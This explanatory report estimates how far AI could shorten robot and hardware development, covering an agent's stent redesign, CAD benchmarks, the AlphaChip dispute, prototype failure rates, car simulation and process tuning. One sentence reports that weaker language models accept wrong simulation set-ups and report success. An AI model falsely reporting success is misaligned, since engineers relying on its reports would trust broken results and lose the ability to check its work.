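An AI agent, a language model that can use software tools over many steps, can reduce the number of design rounds. Starostina and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the design of a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. When a balloon expands the stent, strain concentrates in the bends of its zigzag struts. The agent could change about 1,650 values in the CAD model and run up to 15 simulations of about two hours each. After each round, it read the strain in every bend and wrote new design files.

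The agent reduced the strain measure by 32%, for $19 in model fees. Tosca, an established industrial program for improving shapes, reduced it by about 10% with the same number of simulations and then stopped improving. Three-quarters of the agent's gain came from its first three designs, which it based only on the results for the original stent. An ordinary search that varied all 1,650 values would need more than 15 simulations just to begin.

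The team checked an earlier design by the same agent in a more detailed simulation, which also covered the crimping of the stent onto the balloon. The improvement in strain shrank from 25% to 14%, although the most damaged spot had 63% less damage. A simplified simulation can therefore overstate a design's benefits, and this check doesn't show whether the detailed one matches a real stent.

The study's 15 simulations took two hours each, or 30 hours if run one after another. Most ran that way because the team had too few software licenses to run several at once. With enough licenses, the agent could have run each round's simulations at the same time and finished its six rounds in about 12 hours of simulation. Even an infinitely fast AI would have to wait that long, unless it needed fewer rounds or had a faster solver. A surrogate like SEAT's would not have helped, because it would have needed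 200 training simulations, far more than the 15 in the whole redesign.

People still wrote the simulation set-up, which defines the loads, the material and the contacts between parts, and prepared the CAD model so that the agent could change it. Starostina and colleagues left the set-up to people because weaker language models accept wrong set-ups and report success. The comparison with Tosca doesn't show how long an engineer would have needed, so the study gives no speedup factor for the whole task.

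As recently as 2025, leading models failed at planning how to machine a simple part. They have since become much better at mechanical design, but are still unreliable at drawing parts from scratch. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) tested 13 AI systems on 100 CAD tasks in September 2026. The grading is strict. A volume that is off by 1% earns no credit for volume, and a part with ten wrong or missing dimensions scores zero. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 working through the company's agent software, scored 61% overall. It scored 85% on rebuilding parts from engineering drawings, up from its predecessor's 63%, but only 40% on building a part from a description and then producing a modified version. No system scored above 44% on these 30 build-and-modify tasks, and all 13 scored zero on five of them.

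GPT-6 Astra scored 57% overall and took 14 minutes per task on average, at a cost of about $3. Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed, because if one dimension in a part is wrong, someone has to find it, and that can take longer than drawing the part.

Each of these tasks involves a single part, whereas Optimus has about 10,000 that have to fit together. *CAD-bench*, a smaller test from 2026, includes threaded pairs and gear trains and simulates their motion to check whether they work. Most models without an agent's tools scored close to zero on these functional tasks, and the best of them scored 60% across all tasks in the test.

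Newer models may do much better. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3%, about twice the score of the other models in its comparison. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, games and data analysis, and Anthropic gives only the overall score. These results therefore show fast progress on paid work in general but don't measure mechanical design separately.

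AI agents can already work through physics research problems quickly and cheaply. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort took a median of about an hour and $15 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol took slightly longer but cost about $3. At these prices, a design team could run every important calculation several times by different methods and compare the answers.

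### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Engineers arrange the machines in a factory so that materials travel short distances and don't get in each other's way. Chip designers solve a related problem called floorplanning. They place large blocks of circuitry, such as memories, so that the wires between them are short and fit into the available space.

In 2020, Google researchers introduced an AI method for this work that the company later named AlphaChip. It divides the chip into a grid, places one block at a time, and learns by trial and error which placements lead to good layouts. Their 2021 article in *Nature* reported that the method did in less than six hours what takes human engineers months. That would be a speedup of a few hundredfold in calendar time. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman" and reports that Google has used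 the method for three generations of its AI chips.

Other researchers had trouble checking this. According to the article, the code was available only on reasonable request, and Google released an open-source version in January 2022, as Communications of the ACM reported. A group that included the chip-design researcher Andrew Kahng then tried to reproduce the results and published its assessment in 2023. Markov (2023) argued in *The False Dawn* that the *Nature* article had withheld most of the inputs and some critical steps. Drawing on two independent evaluations, Markov concluded that Google's method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and accepts harmful ones less and less often.

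Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the critics had not run the method as the *Nature* article describes it. Google's main complaints were that Kahng's group had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other chips before working on the new one, and had used much less computing power. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, Google also said that *Nature* had investigated the article and found in the company's favor. The chipmaker MediaTek announced that it would use the method, and Google released a pre-trained version.

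The objection about pre-training is fair, since a method that learns from experience should do worse without any. But the reply doesn't settle whether AlphaChip is faster or better than the alternatives. Google's use of the layouts in real chips shows that they are good enough to manufacture, but not how commercial software would have done on the same chips with the same computing power. Google has kept the data for those chips private, so there has been no direct comparison, as Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)* notes. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), by researchers who work on similar methods, also criticizes AlphaChip's low sample efficiency: it needs many trial layouts to learn.

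The claimed speedup of a few hundred times is therefore unproven. It also leaves out pre-training, much as SEAT's factor of 350 leaves out the training simulations. Google also claims that AlphaChip saved thousands of hours of human effort per chip generation, but this is a measure of labor rather than waiting time. Saving a team of 20 engineers a total of 4,000 hours, for example, would finish the layout at most five weeks earlier.

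### How much of design is calculation

A trained surrogate model can make a single prediction 100 or more times faster than a full simulation, as long as the new design resembles those it was trained on and a full simulation confirms the final choice. Speedups this large are much rarer for a complete study that starts without training data.

How much this shortens the design stage depends on how much of it engineers spend waiting for calculations. Good figures are hard to find, and the share surely varies, since a bracket needs a few minutes of simulation and a car body needs many long crash runs. Engineers spend the rest of the stage choosing a concept, drawing parts, setting up simulations, interpreting results and agreeing on changes with the people who design neighboring parts.

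Suppose calculations take 30% of the design time. If a surrogate does them 350 times as fast and nothing else changes, the design stage becomes only 1.4 times as fast. If calculations take 60% of the time, it becomes 2.5 times as fast. Larger gains require AI to do the other work too. If agents did all of that other work ten times as fast, the whole stage would be about 14 times as fast in the 30% case.

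That last result assumes that a surrogate is available. If a new kind of machine has no surrogate and its simulations run no faster than before, the same tenfold faster agents would speed up the stage by a factor of only 2.7. Better solvers would help, as would an AI that needed fewer rounds, as the stent agent did. More computers would also help if many simulations could run at once. A tenfold speedup of design is therefore plausible for variations on familiar machines once agents can reliably draw and check whole assemblies. For the first robot of a new type, it also requires a way to avoid or shorten the slow simulations.

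## Fewer failed prototypes

A design that has passed every simulation can still fail on the test bench, and the team then has to build and test another prototype. How many of these cycles superhuman AI could save depends on why prototypes fail and how many prototypes a good human team needs.

### Where simulations go wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys why real robots behave differently from simulated ones. It mainly covers control software that learns in simulation, but engineers rely on the same kinds of model when they choose a motor or gear.

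Contact between surfaces is a major source of error in simulation. Real materials deform under pressure, and friction changes with sliding speed. Most simulators use simpler rules to run faster, so a simulated hand may hold an object that a real one drops. Real motors also respond late, and gears have backlash, a little play between the teeth. A battery's voltage drops under heavy load, which can leave a joint short of torque when it needs the most. Heat changes how motors and sensors perform, and wear changes the stiffness and play of the joints. Two robots built from the same drawings also differ, because every part varies within its tolerance.

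Humanoids have several of the features that make this worse. In two-legged robots, the long chain of joints amplifies small errors, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), and most simulations ignore how wear and moisture alter friction. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, lists motor behavior and contact physics among four main mismatches between simulation and reality. Engineers can often fix errors in a robot's geometry or joint limits with a more careful model, but *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes friction, backlash and deformation as harder to eliminate.

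Superhuman AI could correct some of these errors by thinking, for example by writing a better contact model or noticing that the battery is missing from the simulation. But it can't deduce the friction of a new gear coating if nobody has measured it. Some motion, such as that of turbulent air, is chaotic, so even a perfect model can't predict it exactly. Customers also do things that nobody planned for, such as hosing down a warehouse robot. An AI could think of more of these cases than a human team would, though probably not all of them.

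A simulation can be useful without being exact, as long as the result tolerates the remaining errors. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that training in simulation helped drones beat human champions at racing. Hardware engineers can get some of the same tolerance for error by choosing a stronger motor than the robot needs in simulation, but this makes the robot heavier and more expensive.

### How many builds better foresight saves

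Suppose every build passes its tests with the same probability *p*. (This *p* is unrelated to the physical speedup *p* in the earlier formula.) The team always makes one build, and with probability 1 − *p* it has to start over. The expected number of builds *E* is therefore 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives

E = 1/p

| Chance that a build passes | Expected builds | Reduction compared with five builds |
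|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1× |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5× |
| 80% | 1.25 | 4× |
| 95% | 1.05 | 4.75× |
| 100% | 1 | 5× |

Even with perfect foresight, a company that now needs five builds can cut that number by at most a factor of 5, because it still has to build one working prototype. A team whose prototypes already pass half the time can gain at most a factor of 2. The largest gains therefore go to teams that fail often, such as those working on a new kind of machine.

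Raising a build's chance of passing from 20% to 80% is harder than it looks. Suppose a robot has 20 subsystems that fail independently, and the build passes only if all of them work. At a 20% chance of passing, each subsystem works about 92% of the time. To reach 80%, each must work about 99% of the time, so the AI has to prevent roughly six out of every seven faults.

The model also leaves out that human engineers fix what broke, which makes their next build more likely to pass. If the chance starts at 20% and rises by 20 percentage points after each failure, the team needs only 2.5 builds on average. Perfect foresight would then cut the number of builds by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5. The gain is also limited because products usually go through engineering, design and production verification, and each stage needs at least one build. A company that expects two builds per stage could go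 from six builds to three without skipping a stage, but no lower.

The calendar time for a project is the number of builds multiplied by the time each round takes. Suppose a round consists of 3 weeks of design changes, 6 weeks of making and assembling parts, and 3 weeks of testing. Five rounds take 60 weeks. At an 80% pass rate, the expected time falls to 15 weeks, or just under 12 if AI also makes the design changes ten times as fast. With perfect foresight and instant design, making and testing one prototype still takes 9 weeks. That is 6.7 times as fast as the original 60 weeks, so a tenfold speedup would also require faster machining or testing.

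A company can also save time by building several variants at once. If it builds *n* variants, each with an independent chance *p* of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 20%, building five variants per round gives a 67% chance of success in each round. The expected number of rounds drops from 5 to 1.5, while the expected number of prototypes rises from 5 to about 7.4. Companies can build in parallel without AI, so forecasters shouldn't credit AI with all of the time saved.

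But variants often fail for the same reason. If five variants rely on the same wrong friction value, all five may break. AI could help by choosing variants that differ in whatever the team is least sure about.

### Chips that fail the first time

If a manufactured chip has a serious fault, the company has to pay for a new version, called a respin. At the 3-nanometer generation, the masks that print a chip's circuits cost tens of millions of dollars per set, according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Designers therefore spend a lot of time on verification, which means checking the design before manufacturing.

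Only 5% of respondents in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version of a chip was good enough for production. Siemens EDA sells chip-design software and runs the survey with Wilson Research Group. The rate is based on engineers' reports about their own projects, not on independent tests of the chips. The 2026 survey covered 604 people, and 320 of them worked on the kinds of chip that the 5% refers to. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is about 16 people.

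Harry Foster of Siemens EDA recalled in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the first-time success rate was about 30% historically and then 24%. In 2024, Siemens EDA stopped recruiting survey respondents from industry lists and began using a provider that screens people for relevant experience. It therefore advises caution in comparing exact figures across that change, in *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. The fall from 14.4% to 5% came after the change, so the new recruitment method can't explain it.

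Real chip projects need far fewer than the 20 versions that the simple model would predict from a constant 5% chance of success. Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, or five versions in all. Chip teams clearly learn from the first failure, so even an AI that never made a mistake would probably cut the number of versions by a factor of between 2 and 5, not 20.

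Many of the failures come from mistakes in reasoning rather than from physics. Schirrmeister attributed 70% of respins to design errors that follow changes in the specification. Ashish Darbari, who heads the verification company Axiomise, said that on project after project, its engineers find error cases in the first two or three weeks that the designers missed because they ran out of time. Superhuman AI should be good at this work, since it could keep checking long after a human team would have to stop.

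The hardest faults involve the whole system. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips whose blocks each work correctly and whose software starts up in emulation, but which fail once hardware, firmware and power management interact under real conditions. Robots have the same problem, and are also subject to friction, heat and wear. Their first-build success rate could still be higher than 5%, because a prototype robot can be useful with faults that would make a chip unsellable.

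The history of chips also suggests that companies may not use better engineering to build fewer prototypes. For most of the past 20 years, verification tools improved a great deal, but the first-time success rate stayed roughly stable because designs became more complex. A robot maker with superhuman AI could likewise keep building five prototypes and end up with a much better robot.

### Virtual prototypes in the car industry

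Carmakers have replaced many physical prototypes with simulated ones, and several have published how much time this saved. In the clearest case, Porsche's *Cayenne testing under extreme conditions* (2025) reports that digital models largely replaced about 120 individually built test vehicles for the Cayenne Electric. Porsche skipped that stage of prototypes and went straight from digital testing to pre-series cars. Development took 20% less time than with a conventional approach, a speedup of 1.25.

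When Porsche's engineers ran a simulated lap of the Nürburgring racetrack on a test bench with the real drive system and battery, the measurements hardly differed from the simulation's predictions. But pre-production cars still had to start in Scandinavia at −35°C and stay cool in deserts at up to 50°C, and the company still ran endurance tests of the finished design. Avoiding the construction of 120 vehicles saved only a fifth of the time, partly because these tests remained.

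Other carmakers report larger gains. Renault Group says it has halved its development time and that simulation played a significant role. Its engineers can now choose a tire design after one or two sessions in a driving simulator instead of several months of physical prototypes. DW reports an estimate that the electric Twingo would have taken 42 months in a normal development cycle, with much of that spent testing cars in different seasons and at different altitudes. Renault developed it in 100 weeks, according to Autocar's *How Renault has made a new Twingo in 100 weeks*. That is about 1.8 times as fast, but simulation accounts for only part of the speedup, because Renault also worked in China and offered customers fewer options.

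Autocar India's *Volkswagen's new virtual car development strategy cuts time and costs* reports that Volkswagen built 40% fewer prototypes in 2024. The company wants to develop a new model on an existing platform in 30 to 36 months instead of 48 to 60, which would make development about 1.6 times as fast.

These figures come from the companies, which chose their own baselines. They describe human engineers with good simulators, so superhuman AI could do better. Still, all the figures fall between 1.25 and 2, even though cars are a familiar product whose simulations draw on decades of test data.

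General Motors is trying a similar approach on a less settled technology. According to Lichtenberg (2026, *GM simulated 300,000 EV battery designs before building a single cell*), it simulated 300,000 battery-cell designs before building one. The simulations took 34,000 years of computer time, or about six weeks per design. We will learn more about whether this approach reduces failed prototypes from how well the first physical cells match their simulations than from the number of designs GM simulated.

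### Whether AI chooses better experiments

Engineers can also build fewer prototypes by learning more from each one. The best measurement of this ability in AI comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, using eight open-ended tasks such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested proposed experiments in words, and every run used the same separate coding agent to carry them out. Each run had up to 40 hours on a single graphics processor.

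Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. They used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient. If the expert needed 40 hours of processor time to reach a certain score, the model would typically need about 17. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even at the lower end the model is more efficient than the best human attempts. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

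The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An earlier post, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, described the skill of picking the right experiment as a multiplier on computing power. Models are now superhuman at the part of that skill that TasteVal measures, but TasteVal gives them the problem, so it doesn't test whether they can find one worth solving.

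This result is relevant to hardware because the experiments ran one after another. A multiplier of 2.3 means the model reached the same result in less than half the experimental time on the same equipment, much as a better engineer might need fewer build-test cycles. If the factor carried over directly, a team that now needs five builds would need about two. But the multiplier for computer experiments can keep growing because an AI can always run a shorter experiment, while testing a complete robot requires building a whole prototype.

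There is good reason to doubt that it would carry over directly. TasteVal's tasks have clear scores, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, but robot designers often have to work without a clear score. For example, a gripper can pass every test and still annoy the workers who use it. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four TasteVal tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54 times. That comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had known how their work would be scored, and with only four tasks the drop could be chance.

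Models were also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human runs, experts first measured how much results varied between identical experiments, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This weakness would matter more for hardware, where a team may have only three prototypes, each slightly different.

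Models are getting better at predicting results, however, which could directly reduce the number of prototypes that need to be built. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results in the same run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. An AI that could predict a prototype's test results this way would need to build only the designs whose results it was unsure about. These were computer experiments, though, and none of the car and robot studies above includes a comparable test.

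### What nobody can work out without measuring

Optimists can point out that engineers leave much of the information from their tests unused. A human team might stop a test at the first fault and fix it, while an AI that studied every sensor reading could find several others in the same build. If a design has six faults and each failed build reveals one, the team needs seven builds, including the final one that passes, but it needs only three builds if each failure reveals three faults.

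Companies also have old test data that no engineer could read in full. Notebookcheck reports that Nissan is using Monolith's AI software on test records from ninety years of vehicle development to try to run fewer physical tests. Nissan first used the software on the new electric Leaf. Superhuman AI might find causes of failure in these records that Nissan's engineers missed.

Critics reply that reasoning can't replace a measurement that nobody has made. Ninety years of car tests include little data on how a humanoid's finger tendons stretch after a million grasps. Aljalbout and colleagues also note that some properties are hard to measure precisely and change over time. To move from simulation to reality, they recommend a method that includes testing on the real robot, correcting the simulation and training again. More intelligence may let engineers repeat this loop fewer times, but they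 still have to get the data.

This objection is correct about data but applies less to complete prototypes. Engineers can measure the friction of a gear coating on a small rig in a few days, without building a robot. Similarly, but on a larger scale, Porsche's test bench ran the drive, battery and charging system together without a car. An AI that could identify missing measurements could order dozens of such tests at once while the rest of the design continued. Engineers would then need the complete prototype mainly to find problems that appear only when the parts work together.

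Tesla's trouble with the hands of Optimus fits this approach fairly well. A hand combines contact, friction and wear, so AI would need a lot of physical data to predict when one will break. But hands are small enough to test by the hundred on separate rigs, so Tesla doesn't have to finish a new robot to try each new hand.

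## Process optimization and production ramp-up

A finished design specifies the shape of each part but not how the machines should make it. Engineers must still choose hundreds of machine settings, such as the temperature of a mold, the speed of a cutter or the current in a weld. These settings determine how many parts the line makes per hour and its yield, the share of parts that are good.

Small faults add up because a product passes through many steps. If each of 100 steps spoils 1% of the parts, only 37% come out good, compared with 90% if each step spoils 0.1%. Engineers can't reach the lower rate by trying every combination of settings, because even a single process with 11 settings, each with ten possible levels, has 100 billion combinations. Instead, they change one or two settings at a time, relying on what they know about the process, or let an algorithm choose the trials.

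### How Bayesian optimization chooses the next trial

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding good settings in few trials. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, describe its two parts, a statistical model of the process and a rule for picking the next trial. A typical search runs like this:

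1. Engineers choose the settings to vary, their limits, and a score that combines speed and quality.
2. They run a few trials, often with random settings, and measure the results.
3. Software fits a statistical model to the results, usually a Gaussian process. For every untested combination, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is small near past trials and grows with distance from them.
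4. A rule called an acquisition function combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one number for each candidate.
5. The machine runs the candidate with the highest number. The software adds the result to its data and goes back to step 3, until the process meets its target or the budget runs out.

One simple acquisition function is

a(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

where μ is the predicted score of the settings x, σ is the uncertainty, and κ sets how much the search values exploring. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 80% ± 2 for one combination and 76% ± 8 for another. With κ = 1, they get 82 and 84, so the machine tries the second one, even though its predicted yield is lower. With κ = 0, the search would stay near the best result so far and could miss something much better.

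Bayesian optimization software usually picks a trial in seconds or minutes, but the machine often takes hours to run it. The method therefore saves time mainly by reducing the number of trials.

### Engineers against algorithms

The most careful comparison with human engineers, *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), turned process optimization into a game at the chip-equipment maker Lam Research. Players had to find 11 settings for a simulated plasma that etches a deep, narrow hole into silicon dioxide, so that six measurements all met their targets. They paid $1,000 for each recipe (a full set of settings), plus $1,000 per batch of recipes. Only about 0.003% of random recipes met the targets.

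The best of six professional engineers had more than seven years of experience and reached the target for $105,000. Kanarik and colleagues then ran three versions of Bayesian optimization 100 times each. Every run started from 32 random recipes and used no prior knowledge of plasmas. Only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target for less than the engineer had spent. The researchers stopped the others at $105,000, except for one that they let continue, which reached the target at $739,000.

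The algorithms did much better when the expert went first and then gave them the results and narrower limits for the settings. At the best handover point, the best algorithm reached the target for a median total of $52,000, about half the expert's cost. Handing over earlier gave the algorithm too little guidance, and waiting longer meant paying for the expert's recipes when the algorithm would have chosen better ones.

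This second result is more relevant to superhuman AI than the 13 wins in 300, because an AI that knew as much about plasmas as the expert could do both the expert's part of the work and the algorithm's. But the factor of 2 is a saving in cost, and the saving in time could be smaller, because the engineers ran four recipes per batch on average while the algorithms ran one. $10,000 pays for two batches of four recipes or five batches of one, so if every batch takes a day, the cheaper search can take longer.

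Newer systems already combine engineering knowledge with a search algorithm. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives a language model process manuals and tools for correcting the masks that print chip patterns. Bayesian optimization can tune only settings chosen in advance, but this agent can also write a new rule when an unfamiliar error appears. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an agent sets up Bayesian optimization for a stated goal and runs it on two live laboratory platforms.

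### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory connects an algorithm that chooses experiments to machines that carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that measured the benefit of these laboratories. In the median case, a reference method needed 6 times as many experiments as the algorithm to reach a given result. This ratio, called the acceleration factor, ranged from 1.3 to 100.

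The factor of 100 comes from a simulated search for better thin metal films, in which 100 experiments chosen by an algorithm did as well as 10,000 random ones. Most of the other studies also compared their algorithms with random or evenly spaced experiments, but no competent process engineer works that way. The factor of 1.3 comes from one of the few comparisons with people, in which an algorithm took 10 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis and human experts took 13 or 14.

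That problem had only one setting, so the experts had few ways to go wrong. A harder test compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten dimensions to search. The chemists got 15% higher yields in the first five experiments, but the algorithm was ahead on average by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did. In the etching game, too, knowledge helped most at the start and the algorithm was better at the end.

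Adesiji and colleagues also found that acceleration tends to rise with the number of settings, and that the algorithm's advantage over random sampling is largest after 10 to 20 experiments per setting, or 110 to 220 experiments for a process with 11 settings. Random variation between experiments makes the search longer, especially when only a small share of the possible combinations of settings works well. This variation is high on a new production line because its materials and machines are not yet consistent.

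### Results on industrial machines

Algorithms reduce waiting the most when each trial takes seconds. In *Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Petrovic, Susto and Cenedese (2026) used an algorithm to tune two settings of the controller that regulates the current in an electric motor. Technicians usually do this by trial and error. The algorithm ran 15 trials on a real motor in a minute and a half, or 100 trials in 12 minutes, and its settings performed about as well as the technicians'. The motor carried no load, so the test leaves out many of the conditions in a robot's joint. But robot makers have to tune many motors, and AI could speed up that work a great deal.

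The laser study by Leeftink and colleagues is closer to a typical production problem. The team, from Radboud University and the machine maker ASMPT, used Bayesian optimization to tune a laser that cuts finished wafers into chips. The laser passes over each wafer three times, with 11 settings in all. Too much energy weakens the chips, and the wrong combination of settings breaks pieces off their edges. The algorithm first used quick optical measurements to find settings that avoided such damage. It then moved on to strength tests, which break at least ten chips from each side for every combination.

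The search took 174 trials and about three weeks. An engineer usually needs two to four weeks for a new product, so the algorithm took about as long as an engineer, a calendar speedup of roughly 1. The settings the algorithm inferred from its data cut 3.25 wafers per hour, 8% more than the engineer's 3.01. When an engineer refined those settings, the rate rose to 4.03, 34% above the original 3.01. The algorithm also found some settings that worked well but went against engineers' rules of thumb.

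The laser ran about eight trials a day, and faster thinking would hardly have changed that. At that pace, the algorithm would have had to succeed in about 17 trials to finish ten times sooner, little more than one trial per setting. A hundredfold speedup would leave fewer than two trials, which would be enough only if an AI already knew almost everything about how the laser affects the material. This is realistic for a second factory making the same product, since it can copy the first one's settings and correct for small differences between machines. Leeftink and colleagues expect that data from similar materials could shorten the search from weeks to days.

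Adding knowledge to an optimization doesn't always help. In 25 experiments, engineers blended recycled plastic with three other ingredients and found two blends that were stiff and tough enough. In *When Less is More*, Weichert, Ernis and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on these results with Bayesian optimization. They gave the algorithm old test results and suppliers' data sheets, but this increased the number of variables from four to eleven, and the algorithm did worse than the engineers. With only the four ingredients as variables, it proposed ten suitable blends, although the best was slightly further from the melt flow target than the engineers' best. A model fitted to the engineers' results scored these blends, without new physical trials. A more capable AI would probably have noticed sooner that the extra variables made the results worse, but it would still have had only a few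 dozen relevant experiments to learn from.

### From single processes to a whole line

The laser study found almost no speedup for one process, but a whole production line could still gain a lot, because process engineers are scarce and the algorithm needed only a technician to run the machine. If a new line has 200 processes that each take three weeks to tune, ten engineers who each work on one process at a time need 60 weeks. If AI could do the engineers' job on every process at once, the work would take three weeks, a 20-fold speedup even though each trial would take as long as before.

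A real line would gain less than that, because later stations need parts from earlier ones and a change at one station can disrupt the next. The company would also need enough measuring equipment and spare material for 200 searches at once. Some faults appear only when the line runs at full speed, which it can't do until someone has fixed the slower stations. A company that already has plenty of engineers would also gain less.

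Greater intelligence can't eliminate the time it takes to count defects. A team has to make about 4,700 parts at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 99% yield and a 99.5% yield at the usual 5% significance level. A press that makes one part a minute would take more than three days per setting. At several hundred robots a week, Tesla would need months to compare two versions of a final assembly step this way.

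AI could avoid much of this by measuring something more informative than whether a part is good or bad. For example, the force needed to press a bearing into its seat may reveal a bad fit within the first few dozen parts. This works only if the AI knows which measurements predict failures, and for a new kind of joint it may first have to learn that from endurance tests.

None of these studies timed a ramp-up from the first unit to full output. A speedup of tenfold or more seems possible for work delayed by a wait for engineers and for tuning that needs only short trials. For the trials themselves, the comparisons with skilled people support a speedup factor of about 1 to 2.

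### Learning curves

Forecasters usually estimate the later improvement in production from a learning curve, the regular fall in unit cost as cumulative production grows. If the first unit costs C₁, a unit made after x units costs

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

where b is larger when costs fall faster. A 20% fall with each doubling means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

Todd takes the 20% fall in cost per doubling from solar energy. When Todd wrote, humanoid robots cost about $100,000 each, and manufacturers made perhaps 10,000 a year. A thousandfold rise in production is about ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to roughly $10,000. Todd counts doublings of yearly output, but if output grows at a steady rate, cumulative output eventually doubles just as often. A humanoid needs about a tenth of a car's materials, so Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall to $1,000 to $2,000.

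The result depends heavily on the 20% cost reduction per doubling. Todd cites estimates from 5% to 40% for other industries. After ten doublings, a $100,000 robot would cost about $60,000 at 5% and $600 at 40%.

Davidson and Hadshar collect similar estimates by sector in Forethought's note. They give how many doublings it takes to halve the cost, and the last column here converts those numbers into Todd's measure.

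| Sector | Doublings of production that halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13% to 29% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |

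Todd's 20% almost matches the figure for the whole economy. The figure for robots implies that they would become far cheaper, but it comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that doesn't provide the raw data. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the growth rate of robots would double after one to five doublings.

A learning curve relates cost to the amount produced, not to time. At one doubling a year, Todd's thousandfold rise in production takes ten years, and at two doublings a year it takes five. Costs fall faster in the second case even if nobody learns more from each robot. A forecaster who assumes faster growth has already included some of the faster fall in costs, and adding that part again as an engineering speedup would count it twice.

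The curve also doesn't separate the causes of falling costs. As production grows, workers get better with practice, and companies build larger factories, buy cheaper materials and do research. Superhuman AI could do the research before the robots existed, but it couldn't get the benefits of a larger factory without building one.

### Learning ten times as much from each robot

In an online discussion of Forethought's note, a reader argued that learning curves should be steeper for a superintelligence, because it needs fewer experiments and less hands-on experience than people do. One of the note's authors replied with a simple model. Suppose a superintelligence learns ten times as much from each robot it makes. After x robots, it knows as much as human engineers would after 10x, so the cost becomes

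C(10x) = 10^(−b) · C(x)

If the cost falls 20% per doubling, 10^(−b) is 0.48. The superintelligence gets a head start of 3.3 doublings, because 2^3.3 is about 10. This roughly halves the cost once, and each later doubling still lowers it by 20%. Todd's robot would cost about $5,000 after ten doublings instead of $10,000.

How much a head start of 3.3 doublings lowers costs depends on the sector. If one doubling halves the cost, as ARK Invest estimates for robots, the head start cuts it by a factor of ten. If halving the cost takes five doublings, it falls by a factor of only 1.6. The head start saves a little over three years at one doubling a year, and less when production grows faster.

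The model also assumes that the superintelligence can learn ten times as much as people did from the robots already made. Old records may not contain enough detail for that. If it learns faster only from new robots, the head start is zero on the first day and grows with production. The delay is short, because by the time cumulative production has doubled, the superintelligence has learned as much as people would from 11 times the original production.

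The reader objected that ability should do more than shift the curve, and asked whether ten-year-olds building robots would only need to build ten times as many as Tesla to reach the same cost. The author thought the children might never build a working robot, or might get stuck at a very high cost. Similarly, human progress might stop at a cost that a superintelligence could beat.

But the author thought a permanently steeper curve would have strange consequences. If costs fell by 40% per doubling for a superintelligence and by 20% for people, the superintelligence would get Todd's robot down to about $600 after ten doublings. People would need almost 23 doublings to reach that price, so they would have to build about 7,600 times as many robots as the superintelligence. This ratio would keep growing with production, and the author saw no reason for that.

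The reader replied that the ratio becomes extreme whenever one group stops making progress. It also becomes extreme when modern engineers succeed on the first try at something earlier people managed only after many failures, such as building a rope bridge that holds the planned weight. The author agreed that people might hit a ceiling that a superintelligence didn't, but saw this as the superintelligence continuing along the same curve, not a steeper one. The author also accepted that a superintelligence might find a much better way of doing research, which could look like a steeper curve.

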